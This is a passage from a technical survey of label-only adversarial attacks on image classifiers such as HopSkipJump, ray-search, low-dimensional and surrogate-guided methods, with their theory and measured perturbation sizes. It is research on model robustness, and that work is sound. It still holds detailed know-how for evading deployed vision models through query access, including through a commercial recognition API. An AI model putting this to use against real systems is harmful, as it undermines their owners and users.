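For a CIFAR-10 image at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original, the test distance δ is 10/3,072, which changes each pixel value by about 0.015 grey levels on average. The attack therefore assumes that the model accepts pixel values between whole grey levels.

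The choice of δ depends on how close the binary search gets to the boundary. The search leaves the image up to θ‖x̃ − x*‖ short of it. A random vector of length δ has a component of only about δ/√d perpendicular to the boundary, by the same argument as for random noise. If that component is much smaller than the remaining gap, nearly every test image is adversarial and the labels provide almost no information. Chen and colleagues therefore set δ to √d times the largest possible gap, which gives ‖x̃ − x*‖ / d.

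*HopSkipJump* tested values from a hundredth to a hundred times its proposed δ on a CIFAR-10 network and compared each gradient estimate with the true gradient. The proposed value gave the closest estimates on average. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) could increase δ by several orders of magnitude with hardly any effect on the results, but it also loosened the binary search in proportion, keeping δ/θ fixed relative to the distance. I think the two tests together suggest that the ratio matters much more than δ itself.

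### Subtracting the average answer

Because the binary search keeps the adversarial end of its interval, the test images around x_t can be adversarial more often than not. Suppose 90 out of 100 are. The plain average is then mostly a sum of 90 random vectors that all received the same answer. To reduce this noise, the attack subtracts the mean answer φ̄, which is 0.8 here:

g = (1/(B − 1)) × [(φ₁ − φ̄)u₁ + … + (φ_B − φ̄)u_B]

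The 90 successes now have a weight of 0.2 each and the 10 failures a weight of −1.8 each. This multiplies the variance of the estimate by roughly 1 − φ̄², a 64% reduction in this example. With a 55–45 split the reduction is only about 1%, which is roughly the variance that estimating φ̄ from the same 100 answers adds. This matches a result by Chen and colleagues, who prove that the subtraction reduces the variance once the mean answer is further from zero than roughly 1/√B. In their CIFAR-10 test, the subtraction helped most when δ was badly chosen. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regard the improvement as slight and leave the subtraction out of their own attack.

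### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem applies to an attacker who knows the gradient. It covers binary classification and assumes that S is smooth and that its gradient stays away from zero on the boundary. If the step size is ‖x_t − x*‖ / t^q with q between 1/2 and 1, then

1 − cos(angle between x_t − x* and the gradient) ≤ C × t^(q−1)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the line from the original to x_t eventually meets the boundary at a right angle. Such an image is a stationary point, where a very small move along the boundary barely changes the distance to the original. On a flat boundary, only the closest point is stationary. A boundary with two bulges towards the original has a stationary point on each, and the attack can end up on the more distant one.

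The algorithm uses q = 1/2, which is just outside the range the theorem covers, so the case for it is partly experimental. On CIFAR-10, it did better than dividing the distance by t or not dividing it at all, and much better than steps of constant length. A grid search over step sizes eventually converged about as fast, but used more queries at the start.

A separate theorem deals with the estimated direction. For an image exactly on the boundary, let ḡ be the average of g over all possible draws of the random directions. Then

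cos(angle between ḡ and the gradient) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where L limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. As δ goes to zero the bound goes to 1, and in this sense the estimate is asymptotically unbiased. The bound gives another reason to make δ proportional to 1/d, since the d² then cancels.

Neither theorem bounds the noise after a set number of queries, such as 5,000. The convergence theorem requires the exact gradient and doesn't give a usable value for C. The other theorem describes the average over infinitely many batches, but a single batch of 100 can point in almost any direction. Neither theorem guarantees that the attack finds the closest adversarial example. However, the attack works on some models that break the assumptions, including a random forest, which has no gradient, that Chen and colleagues attacked successfully.

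### How good one estimate is

On a flat boundary, the quality of a single estimate is easy to calculate. Rotate the coordinates so that the first axis is the true direction n, perpendicular to the boundary. A test image is adversarial exactly when the first component of u is positive, so multiplying u by φ always makes that component positive. Its average absolute value is √(2/(πd)), and the B components add up to

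B × √(2/(πd))

In the other d − 1 dimensions the sign φ is unrelated to the component it multiplies. The contributions partly cancel, as in a random walk, and their combined length grows only as √B. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and n is therefore about

B√(2/(πd)) / √(B² × 2/(πd) + B) = 1 / √(1 + πd/(2B))

which is close to √(2B/(πd)) when B is much smaller than d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the same formula as a special case and prove that it becomes exact as B and d grow in proportion.

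| Queries in the batch (B) | Cosine for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) | Cosine for an ImageNet image (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

A cosine of 0.02 is an angle of almost 89°, so the first estimate on an ImageNet image is nearly perpendicular to the true direction. Its cosine is still about eight times that of one random direction, whatever the image size. An attacker needs about 4,900 queries on ImageNet to reach the cosine that 100 queries give on CIFAR-10, because d is 49 times as large.

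The formula assumes that x_t lies exactly on the boundary. Any gap between x_t and the boundary lowers the cosine, but by at most about 40% with the paper's settings for θ and δ. It is fairly safe to assume that the boundary is flat over distances as short as δ. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019), which introduces the qFool attack, also relies on the boundary being locally flat around adversarial examples.

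### Why a poor direction is enough at first

In the earlier ResNet-50 example, the closest boundary point is 0.12 away and the starting image is about 47 away. The first step is 47 long. With a cosine of 0.02, only 0.97 of that is along n, and nearly all the rest is new sideways noise, which raises the sideways distance from 47 to about 66. But the depth also rises from 0.12 to 1.09, so the line between the original and the new point crosses the boundary 11% of the way from the original. The next binary search reduces the distance to about 7.3, by which point the attack has used roughly 150 queries.

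Later iterations gain less, because the steps are shorter and the sideways noise they add eats up more of the progress. If every iteration follows the same calculation, the distance is about 2.2 after 1,000 queries, 0.9 after 5,000 and 0.5 after 20,000. As long as the image is still well above the minimum distance r, these figures roughly follow

distance ≈ 1.3 × r × √(d/Q)

where Q is the number of queries spent on direction estimates so far. A random direction needs a distance of about r√d, and the attack reduces this by about the square root of the number of queries. This is why large images need more of them. With 49 times as many pixel values, it takes 49 times as many queries to get within the same multiple of the minimum.

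The batch size does not appear in this formula. Larger batches give better directions but fewer steps, and on a flat boundary the two effects cancel. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's batch sizes by up to five, each iteration removed more noise, but the distance after a given number of queries hardly changed. The starting batch size of 100 is the main setting that the theory does not determine, and it has little effect.

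### Where the queries go

On a 224×224 colour image, the binary search takes 26 queries, the number of halvings needed to get below 1/d^(3/2). On CIFAR-10 it takes 18. Checking the step takes one query, plus one each time the step is halved. The first iteration on ImageNet therefore uses at least 26 + 100 + 1 = 127 queries, of which 79% go into the direction estimate. That share rises in later iterations because the batches grow while the binary search takes the same number of queries. By 20,000 queries, the attack has completed about 42 iterations, the latest batch has around 650 queries, and direction estimates account for about 94% of the total.

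Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, measured almost the same split in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The direction estimate used 93% of the queries, and the boundary and step-size searches used 7%. *SurFree* (2020), which presents an attack without gradient estimation, also reports that this estimate takes especially many queries in earlier attacks.

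HopSkipJump estimates the gradient with one label query per random direction. Cheng and colleagues' earlier Opt attack instead runs a binary search along each random direction to measure the distance to the boundary. This gives more information per direction, but Opt can test fewer directions with the same number of queries. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, Opt needed 9,731 queries to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10, compared with 1,752 for HopSkipJump.

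The test queries within a batch don't depend on one another, so an attacker can send them all at once. During the binary search, the attacker has to wait for each answer before choosing the next image. Batching therefore also makes HopSkipJump faster than the Boundary Attack, in which nearly every query depends on the previous answer.

### The ℓ∞ version

To minimise the largest change to any pixel value, HopSkipJump uses only the signs of the estimated direction, as FGSM does with the true gradient:

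x̃ = x_t + ξ × sign(g), with ξ = ‖x_t − x*‖∞ / √t

Every pixel value moves by the same amount ξ. The attack also returns to the boundary differently, by clipping each pixel value to within a distance c of its original value. It uses binary search to find the smallest c that keeps the image adversarial. Mixing the image with the original would shrink all changes in proportion, including those that are already small. The search is finer here, with θ = 1/d², and takes 35 queries on a 224×224 colour image.

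The signs are only slightly more accurate than guesses. If the true gradient's values are roughly normally distributed, a cosine of 0.14 means that about 55% of the signs are correct, and a cosine of 0.02 means about 50.7%. These small advantages add up over thousands of pixel values. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Chen and colleagues report median ℓ∞ distances of 0.023, 0.008 and 0.005 after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 untargeted queries, or about 6, 2 and 1 grey levels. On ImageNet, the corresponding distances are 0.057, 0.017 and 0.007, or about 15, 4 and 2 grey levels.

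### How much noise is left after a given number of queries

The table gives Chen and colleagues' median ℓ2 distances for HopSkipJump, with the average change in grey levels per pixel value in brackets. The CIFAR-10 network is a 20-layer ResNet and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

| Model and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 (2.6) | 0.21 (1.0) | 0.13 (0.6) |
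| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 (11.6) | 0.41 (1.9) | 0.21 (1.0) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.75 (6.4) | 2.30 (1.5) | 0.84 (0.6) |
| ImageNet, targeted | 71.99 (47.3) | 38.79 (25.5) | 10.95 (7.2) |

Untargeted attacks leave much more noise on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at every query budget, measured in raw ℓ2 distance. Per pixel value, the ImageNet noise is about two and a half times as large at 1,000 queries, but the gap has disappeared by 20,000. The ImageNet attack had not converged after 25,000 queries, the most that Chen and colleagues allowed in this comparison, so its distances would have kept falling with more queries.

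The flat-boundary calculation gave 2.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for the untargeted ImageNet attack. The measured medians are about four times as high at 1,000 queries and less than twice as high at 20,000. Part of the difference may come from the test images, since r = 0.12 comes from Brendel and colleagues' experiments. Curvature is probably the larger cause early on, because the first steps are tens of units long, and a boundary that is flat in the tiny region sampled around x_t need not be flat over that distance.

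These medians also depend on the setup. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images in ten classes, while the CIFAR-10 figures come from 1,000 images. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images and needed 1,752 queries to reach a median of 10, while Chen and colleagues were below 10 after 1,000. The two papers' results differ more for the Boundary Attack, which reached 10 after 4,555 queries in Debenedetti and colleagues' later tests but was still at 31.95 after 5,000 in Chen and colleagues' comparison. HopSkipJump is more efficient in both papers, but its early advantage over the Boundary Attack looks smaller in the newer one.

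### Why targeted attacks lag

After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the median targeted perturbation is 13 times as large as the untargeted one. Some gap is unavoidable because a targeted attack must produce one particular label out of the 999 wrong ones. The number of classes seems to matter in the other datasets too. After 1,000 queries, the targeted perturbation is 4.5 times as large as the untargeted one on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and about 30 times as large on a ResNet for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of 10.

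A more distant target region explains only part of the result. Suppose the closest image with the target label were 1 away from the original, about eight times as far as in the untargeted example, and the attack started 90 away. On a flat boundary, HopSkipJump would still get down to about 17 within 1,000 queries, but the measured median is 72. The boundary of the target region is evidently far from flat on this scale, so a long step in the estimated direction reduces the distance much less than the calculation predicts.

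Chen and colleagues suspect that the starting image can trap a targeted attack in a poor local minimum. They pick this image at random from the target class, so it may lie in a part of the target region where following the boundary offers no good route to the original image. An untargeted attack is probably harder to trap because it can cross between many wrong labels on the way.

HopSkipJump also takes only about five steps in its first 1,000 queries on ImageNet. Most of those queries test points very close to an image that is still far from the original. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) makes this criticism of gradient-estimating attacks in general, and proposes using edges in the target image to get closer to the original before estimating gradients. Chen and colleagues had left better starting images to future work. With random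 starting images, they needed 10,000 to 20,000 queries to produce good targeted examples on ImageNet, compared with about 1,000 for untargeted ones.

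## Later decision-based attacks and what each changes

On a flat boundary, HopSkipJump finds an adversarial image at a distance of about 1.3 × r × √(d/Q) from the original, where r is the shortest distance to the boundary, d the number of pixel values and Q the number of queries used to estimate directions. A later attack can reduce this distance by searching fewer dimensions, or by getting part of the direction from a source other than the target's labels. Other attacks collect the same kind of information as HopSkipJump but use it differently. Some of these changes reduce the final noise, while others only reach the same noise with fewer queries.

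### Ray search

Cheng and colleagues' Opt attack describes a perturbation by its direction θ alone. For an original image x, define

f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x + λθ/‖θ‖ is adversarial

If the ray from x never reaches an adversarial image, f(θ) is infinite. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest f. Unlike the label, f usually changes gradually with direction, so the attacker can follow its slope. But computing each value of f requires a binary search.

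Sign-OPT, published in 2020, avoids most of these searches. Suppose the boundary is 10 away along θ. To test a slightly different direction, θ + εu, the attacker queries the image 10 away in that direction. If the image is adversarial, the boundary there is at most 10 away, so turning towards u helped; if it has the original label, the boundary is farther away. One query therefore gives the sign of the slope of f along u. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random directions, adds them up with their signs, and turns θ the way that reduces f.

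This is close to what HopSkipJump does, and the estimates are about equally accurate. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, show that for q test directions at right angles to one another

average of cos² = (1/d) × (1 + (2/π)(q − 1))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. With 100 directions and a 224×224 colour image, this gives a cosine of 0.02, the same as for a HopSkipJump batch of 100.

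Xu and colleagues' own attack, ARS-OPT, makes better use of such poor estimates by adding momentum, which accumulates earlier steps so that random errors partly cancel. It maintains the current direction θ and a second vector m, and repeats three steps:

1. Mix the two vectors into a "lookahead" direction, (1 − α)θ + αm.
2. Estimate the gradient of f there with the sign test, then measure how steeply f actually changes along the estimated direction.
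3. Take a short step from the lookahead direction to get the new θ, and update m with a scaled-up version of the same estimate.

The scaling corrects for how little of the gradient one batch recovers. With a cosine of 0.02, the estimate contains on average about 1/2,350 of the true gradient, so the update to m multiplies the estimate by 2,350.

For an idealised version that uses a surrogate, Xu and colleagues prove that the gap to the best distance shrinks like 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that f is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped). However, f depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, and a smooth function of that kind can be convex everywhere only if it is constant. The theorem explains the design, but experiments are needed to tell whether the attack is faster on real networks.

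### Searching fewer dimensions

QEBA, also from 2020, modifies HopSkipJump by drawing test directions from a smaller space. One way to do this is to generate random noise at low resolution and enlarge it. Xu and colleagues use the same method in ARS-OPT-S, a variant that draws its directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions (3×56×56), while the full image can have 268,203 pixel values.

Suppose the small space has m dimensions and the part of the gradient inside it has ρ times the gradient's full length. For a batch of B queries that is small compared with m, the cosine is then about

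ρ × √(2B/(πm)), compared with √(2B/(πd)) in the full space

The smaller space gives a better estimate only if ρ is greater than √(m/d), which is 0.19 for these sizes. A random subspace of 9,408 dimensions has a ρ of almost exactly 0.19, so it does not improve the estimate. The method works because networks respond more to smooth patterns than to fine-grained ones. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that, for 1,000 ImageNet images, low-frequency noise generally raised the loss more than high-frequency noise. SurFree benefits from the same effect by favouring the low frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns.

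Staying in the small space limits how far an attack can later reduce its noise. On a flat boundary, the closest adversarial example in that space is r/ρ away instead of r, so with ρ = 0.5 the attack's noise is at least twice the minimum possible.

### Using the shape of the boundary

CGBA, from 2023, searches for the boundary along a curve rather than the straight line HopSkipJump uses. According to *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026), CGBA first estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary in much the same way as HopSkipJump. It then draws a semicircle in the plane defined by this direction, the original image and the current boundary image. The semicircle's diameter runs from the original to the boundary image, and CGBA uses a binary search along the curve to find where the label changes.

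The semicircle is a good choice because of Thales' theorem. If the boundary is flat, the shortest line to it from the original within the plane meets the boundary at a right angle, and every such right-angled corner lies on the circle, so the binary search finds the closest boundary point in the plane. In the earlier example, where the current image is 5 away and the closest boundary point is 3 away, CGBA reaches 3 in one iteration if its direction is perfect, while HopSkipJump reaches 3.35.

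With realistic directions there is much less to gain. Let c be the cosine between the estimated and the true direction. While the image is still far above the minimum distance, one iteration on a flat boundary gives

(r / new distance)² ≈ (r / old distance)² + c²

Since c² is about 2B/(πd), the distance after Q queries is about 1.25 × r × √(d/Q). HopSkipJump's factor is 1.3, so the better path reduces the distance by only a few per cent. The amount of information in the labels determines how fast both attacks reduce the distance.

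SurFree picks a random plane through the original and the current image and searches it for a closer adversarial image, without estimating a direction. By the same calculation, a random plane adds 1/d on average to the right-hand side above, while each query in a gradient batch adds 0.64/d. To keep up with HopSkipJump, SurFree would have to finish searching each plane in fewer than 1.6 queries on average, but finding out which way to turn can itself take two.

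*Triangle Attack* (2021) also works in random planes. In each plane, the original image, the current adversarial image and a new candidate form a triangle. The attack adjusts the triangle's angles, which determine how much closer the candidate is to the original, until the candidate is adversarial. It doesn't need to estimate a gradient or return to the boundary after each step.

### Borrowing a direction from a surrogate

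A surrogate model can supply part of the direction without queries to the target. SQBA (2024) combines a surrogate's gradient with HopSkipJump's estimate. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogates in ray search with an attack called Prior-OPT, and Xu and colleagues' PARS-OPT adds momentum to it.

PARS-OPT first finds where the current ray crosses the surrogate's boundary. At that point, it computes the gradient of the gap between the two highest competing logits. This gradient points in the same or the opposite direction as the gradient of the surrogate's f. PARS-OPT then uses label queries to measure how quickly the target's f changes along the surrogate's direction. If the surrogate is misleading, the measured slope is close to zero and the direction has little effect, so a bad surrogate mainly wastes queries.

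A surrogate model can be useful even when its gradient is only weakly aligned with the target's. With a cosine similarity of 0.1, the surrogate's gradient is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,400 label queries on a 224×224 colour image.

These attacks require trained networks that recognise the same classes as the target, in addition to access to the target's labels. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, these networks were other ImageNet classifiers, some with an architecture related to the target's. An attacker facing a private model with unusual classes may not have such networks.

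### What each change achieves

Xu and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against two target networks, Inception-v4 (299×299 pixels) and a Swin Transformer (224×224). The table gives selected mean ℓ2 distances. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT use two surrogates here, and SQBA uses one. CGBA-H is the version of CGBA for strongly curved boundaries.

| Attack | Main idea | Inception, untargeted, 2,000 queries | Inception, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
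|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | gradient estimate | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | ray search | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | ray search, momentum | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| SurFree | random planes | 38.48 | 13.82 | 23.15 | 13.06 | 18.73 |
| QEBA | HopSkipJump, fewer dimensions | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | semicircle, fewer dimensions | 15.12 | 4.10 | 11.56 | 7.81 | 10.83 |
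| ARS-OPT-S | ARS-OPT, fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| SQBA | surrogate | 19.03 | 7.42 | – | 7.56 | – |
| Prior-OPT | ray search, surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | Prior-OPT, momentum | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

HopSkipJump looks much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' medians, probably in part because these figures are means. After 10,000 queries, the untargeted distances on Inception range from about 1.5 grey levels for PARS-OPT to 6.8 for SurFree.

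When the attacker has no extra knowledge, searching fewer dimensions helps most. It cuts ARS-OPT's untargeted distance on Inception from 9.30 to 3.92, and QEBA's distance is less than a third of HopSkipJump's. Searching a small space can lead to higher final noise, but this doesn't show up within these query budgets. CGBA-H and QEBA both search fewer dimensions and reach similar distances, as one would expect if the path back to the boundary matters little. SurFree adds less noise than HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries but more after 10,000. Its early lead may come from its low-frequency directions.

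Momentum does not clearly improve untargeted attacks, since ARS-OPT does slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception, but it helps far more in targeted ones. On the Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT's noise falls only from 21.84 to 19.95 between 15,000 and 20,000 queries, while ARS-OPT's has already reached 6.96. Sign-OPT seems stuck in a poor local minimum, and Xu and colleagues believe the lookahead step makes this less likely. So momentum probably lowers the final noise in targeted attacks as well as speeding up the search.

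Surrogates help most early in an attack. After 2,000 untargeted queries on Inception, PARS-OPT has reduced the noise to 9.91, while every attack without a surrogate is still at 15 or more. PARS-OPT's only advantage over Prior-OPT on that network is speed, because the two are nearly level by 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks, ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogate, eventually overtakes PARS-OPT.

The results depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Against the Swin Transformer, Prior-OPT with only a ResNet-50 as surrogate reached 9.62 after 10,000 queries, hardly better than Sign-OPT. Adding a second surrogate, ConViT, which is also a transformer, lowered this to 4.90. Less closely matched surrogates can still help. Against CLIP, a model trained on images and text, PARS-OPT with the same two surrogates reached 8.38, compared with 24.02 for ARS-OPT.

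Most of the distances were still falling when the budget ran out, so a lower distance in the table is evidence of less noise at that budget, but not necessarily at convergence.

### Ray search over signs

For ℓ∞ distances, the attacker can simplify the search by changing every pixel value by the same amount r. The direction is then a list of plus and minus signs. RayS, from 2020, starts with all plus signs. It flips the signs in one half of the list and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction, then tries the other half, then each quarter, and so on towards single pixel values. It measures a distance with a binary search of about ten queries.

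Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *ADBA*, point out that choosing the better of two directions doesn't require either distance. Their attack tests both directions at the same r. If only one of the images is adversarial, that direction is better. If both are, the attack reduces r, and if neither is, it increases r. (When neither direction works at the best r found so far, it simply moves on to the next pair.)

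Suppose each direction succeeds at the chosen r with probability a, independently of the other. The two answers differ with probability 2a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when a = 1/2. ADBA-md, the better version of the attack, therefore tests at the estimated median of the boundary distances. It would then need an average of two rounds, or four queries, per pair. The measured averages were 3.4 to 3.9 queries, but they include pairs that the attack drops after two queries, so they don't directly confirm the calculation.

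Wang and colleagues attacked six ImageNet models with up to 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. On ResNet-50, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.5% of images with a median of 273 queries, and RayS on 98.8% with a median of 721. Both attacks succeed on almost every image, so ADBA-md's advantage is that it needs fewer queries. Because ADBA stops as soon as its noise is within the limit, these results don't show how small it could make the noise.

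HopSkipJump's success rate in the same test was 12.7%. That is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, which implies that more than half of their attacks were well within the limit. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports a similarly low 21% after 5,000 queries. Both papers may have used the ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump and then applied an ℓ∞ limit. Their comparisons with RayS are more informative than those with HopSkipJump.

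That second paper, from January 2026, introduces DPAttack, which replaces RayS's all-plus starting direction. It divides the original image into small blocks and measures how much each frequency varies between them. It then generates random noise with the same frequency profile and keeps only the signs, without querying the target. On ResNet-50, the boundary along this direction was at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS's starting direction and more than 0.3 for ordinary random noise. DPAttack also keeps runs of equal signs intact when flipping them, whereas RayS splits the list of signs at fixed places. This leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units to flip on an ImageNet image instead of about 150,000.

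The table shows success rates on 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and the same limit of 0.05.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack is much faster at very small query budgets, but its advantage disappears by 5,000 queries. Constructing the starting direction is the only step that needs no queries. This version also uses about 15 queries to choose a block size, so it achieves nothing with a budget of 10. On an ImageNet network trained to resist attacks, DPAttack's success rate after 1,000 queries was 48.5%, only slightly above ADBA's 45.0%.

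An ablation on a vision transformer, with 500 queries per image, suggests that DPAttack's frequency-based starting direction and its new search depend on each other. ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images whether it started from the all-plus direction or the frequency-based one. DPAttack's search succeeded on 85.5% from the frequency-based direction. It can't help from the all-plus direction, which has only a single run of signs to work with.

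In a targeted attack, the ray must reach one particular class, and many rays never do. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, tested this with 5,000 images per dataset. They set each ray's direction by taking the signs of the difference between the original image and a second image. On ImageNet, the ray reached the target class in 0.5% of cases when the second image was a random one from some other class, and in 10.1% when it came from the target class. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 21.5% and 38.7%.

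Trying 22 rays would give the attacker a 90% chance of at least one success if each had an independent 10.1% chance, but similar rays tend to fail together. GuidedRay therefore varies its target-class images, checks each resulting direction with a single query, and starts RayS's search from one that works. One query per ray will miss some successes, since the 10.1% comes from scanning 200 distances along each ray. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GuidedRay still had the highest success rate of six attacks at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries on all three datasets. They attribute this largely to finding a usable direction sooner, which is consistent with the slow start of targeted HopSkipJump.

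### An evolutionary search

Duwe and colleagues' attack, DACES, adapts CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that works with a population of candidates, and uses no gradient estimate or model of the boundary's shape. In each generation, DACES draws 23 perturbations from a normal distribution, ranks them by ℓ2 distance with a large penalty for those that leave the label unchanged, and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. On ImageNet, it generates the perturbations at low resolution and enlarges them. The distribution starts centred on the original image and widens until at least one candidate is adversarial, so DACES doesn't have to start from a distant image and move closer.

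To save queries, DACES checks only the candidate closest to the original while its population of 23 is still far from the boundary, and assumes that the others are adversarial too. Once that candidate has the original label, the attack checks about six candidates per generation, and later all 23. This allows 80% more generations on the same query budget.

Duwe and colleagues ran each attack for 30,000 queries on 200 images per network and added up the distances over the whole run, so early progress and low final noise both lower the score. Averaged over seven ImageNet networks, DACES had the best score, about 146,000 compared with 186,000 for HopSkipJump. On an ordinary vision transformer, however, CGBA-H's score was less than half of DACES's. Duwe and colleagues also claim in the abstract that DACES had the best average performance on CIFAR-100, but in their results it averaged about 40,800,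 worse than HopSkipJump at 36,100 and CGBA-H at 32,000.

The ranking of the older attacks also changes between comparisons. In this one, HopSkipJump scored about three times better than CGBA-H on ResNet-50, whereas CGBA-H did much better than HopSkipJump on both networks used by Xu and colleagues. The target network and the way a paper runs its baselines can evidently affect the results more than the differences between the attacks.

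DACES reduces noise most clearly when combined with other attacks. The smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet image has an average ℓ2 distance of 1.44, compared with 2.26 when DACES is excluded. DACES therefore finds much closer adversarial examples on some images where the others do badly. It is also faster than CGBA-H, taking 25 seconds per ImageNet attack on a graphics processor compared with 75.

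### Natural-looking changes instead of small ones

*Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) introduces AdvDiffEdit, an attack that makes larger changes that should still look like part of an ordinary photograph, instead of trying to keep the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance small. It makes these changes with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic images.

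AdvDiffEdit encodes the photograph in the generator's compressed representation and adds a moderate amount of noise. Running the generator in full for every candidate would be slow, so the attack makes a one-step estimate of the final image and queries its label. It tries up to 50 noise patterns and, if one changes the label, uses about 50 more queries to bring the estimate closer to the original. It then runs the full generation process. This can undo the change of label, in which case the attack tries again with less noise, for up to five rounds in all. With these settings, the search takes at most about 500 queries, not counting the checks on finished images.

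Wang and Cullina judge the results mainly by success rate, realism and perceived similarity. They don't count a large ℓ2 distance as a failure, because a slightly different texture or background can change thousands of pixel values without looking suspicious. In their examples, the Boundary Attack left visible noise after 1,000 queries and needed around 20,000 to remove most of it. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) aims to combine this realism with the efficiency of geometric attacks by running the geometric search in a generator's compressed representation instead of in pixels.

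## How much more noise decision-based attacks add

With more than a million queries per image, a decision-based attack adds about as much noise as the white-box attacks of 2017. With 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump adds roughly as much noise as those attacks on the small images of CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it adds about five to eight times as much in an untargeted attack and about twelve times as much in a targeted one. The HopSkipJump ratios are rough because they combine results from different papers.

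### With no practical limit on queries

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack and three white-box attacks on the same networks and scored them the same way. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, 1,000 from MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and 250 from ImageNet. The table gives each attack's untargeted score, the median normalised squared distance in millionths. The last two columns give noise ratios, each the square root of one score divided by another.

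| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack | Boundary Attack's noise ÷ best white-box | Boundary Attack's noise ÷ Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 42,000 | 4,300 | 2,200 | 3,600 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 25 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 1.0 | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
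| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.065 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

The Boundary Attack adds 12% to 28% more noise than the best white-box attack on MNIST and the three ImageNet networks, and practically the same amount on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-50, its score is a third higher than DeepFool's, but this means only 15% more noise.

The Boundary Attack adds 8% to 33% less noise than Carlini–Wagner on the ImageNet networks. However, Brendel and colleagues left Carlini–Wagner at its default settings, which evidently suited ImageNet badly, since DeepFool found smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner on all three networks with far less computation. The Boundary Attack's advantage over Carlini–Wagner is therefore not evidence that labels are more useful than gradients.

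The comparison with the best white-box attack probably understates the gap slightly. It uses the attack with the lowest median, but an attacker who has the model's weights could run all three attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. The median of those perturbations can't be higher than the lowest of the three attacks' medians, and it may well be lower.

For targeted attacks, Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack only with Carlini–Wagner. The Boundary Attack added 16% more noise on MNIST, 5% more on CIFAR-10 and 32% more on VGG-19. The VGG-19 medians come to ℓ2 distances of 1.22 for the Boundary Attack and 0.93 for Carlini–Wagner.

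An attacker needs time to reach this near-parity. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack needed on ResNet-50 would take about 11 hours per image, while 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes.

### How much the white-box figures vary

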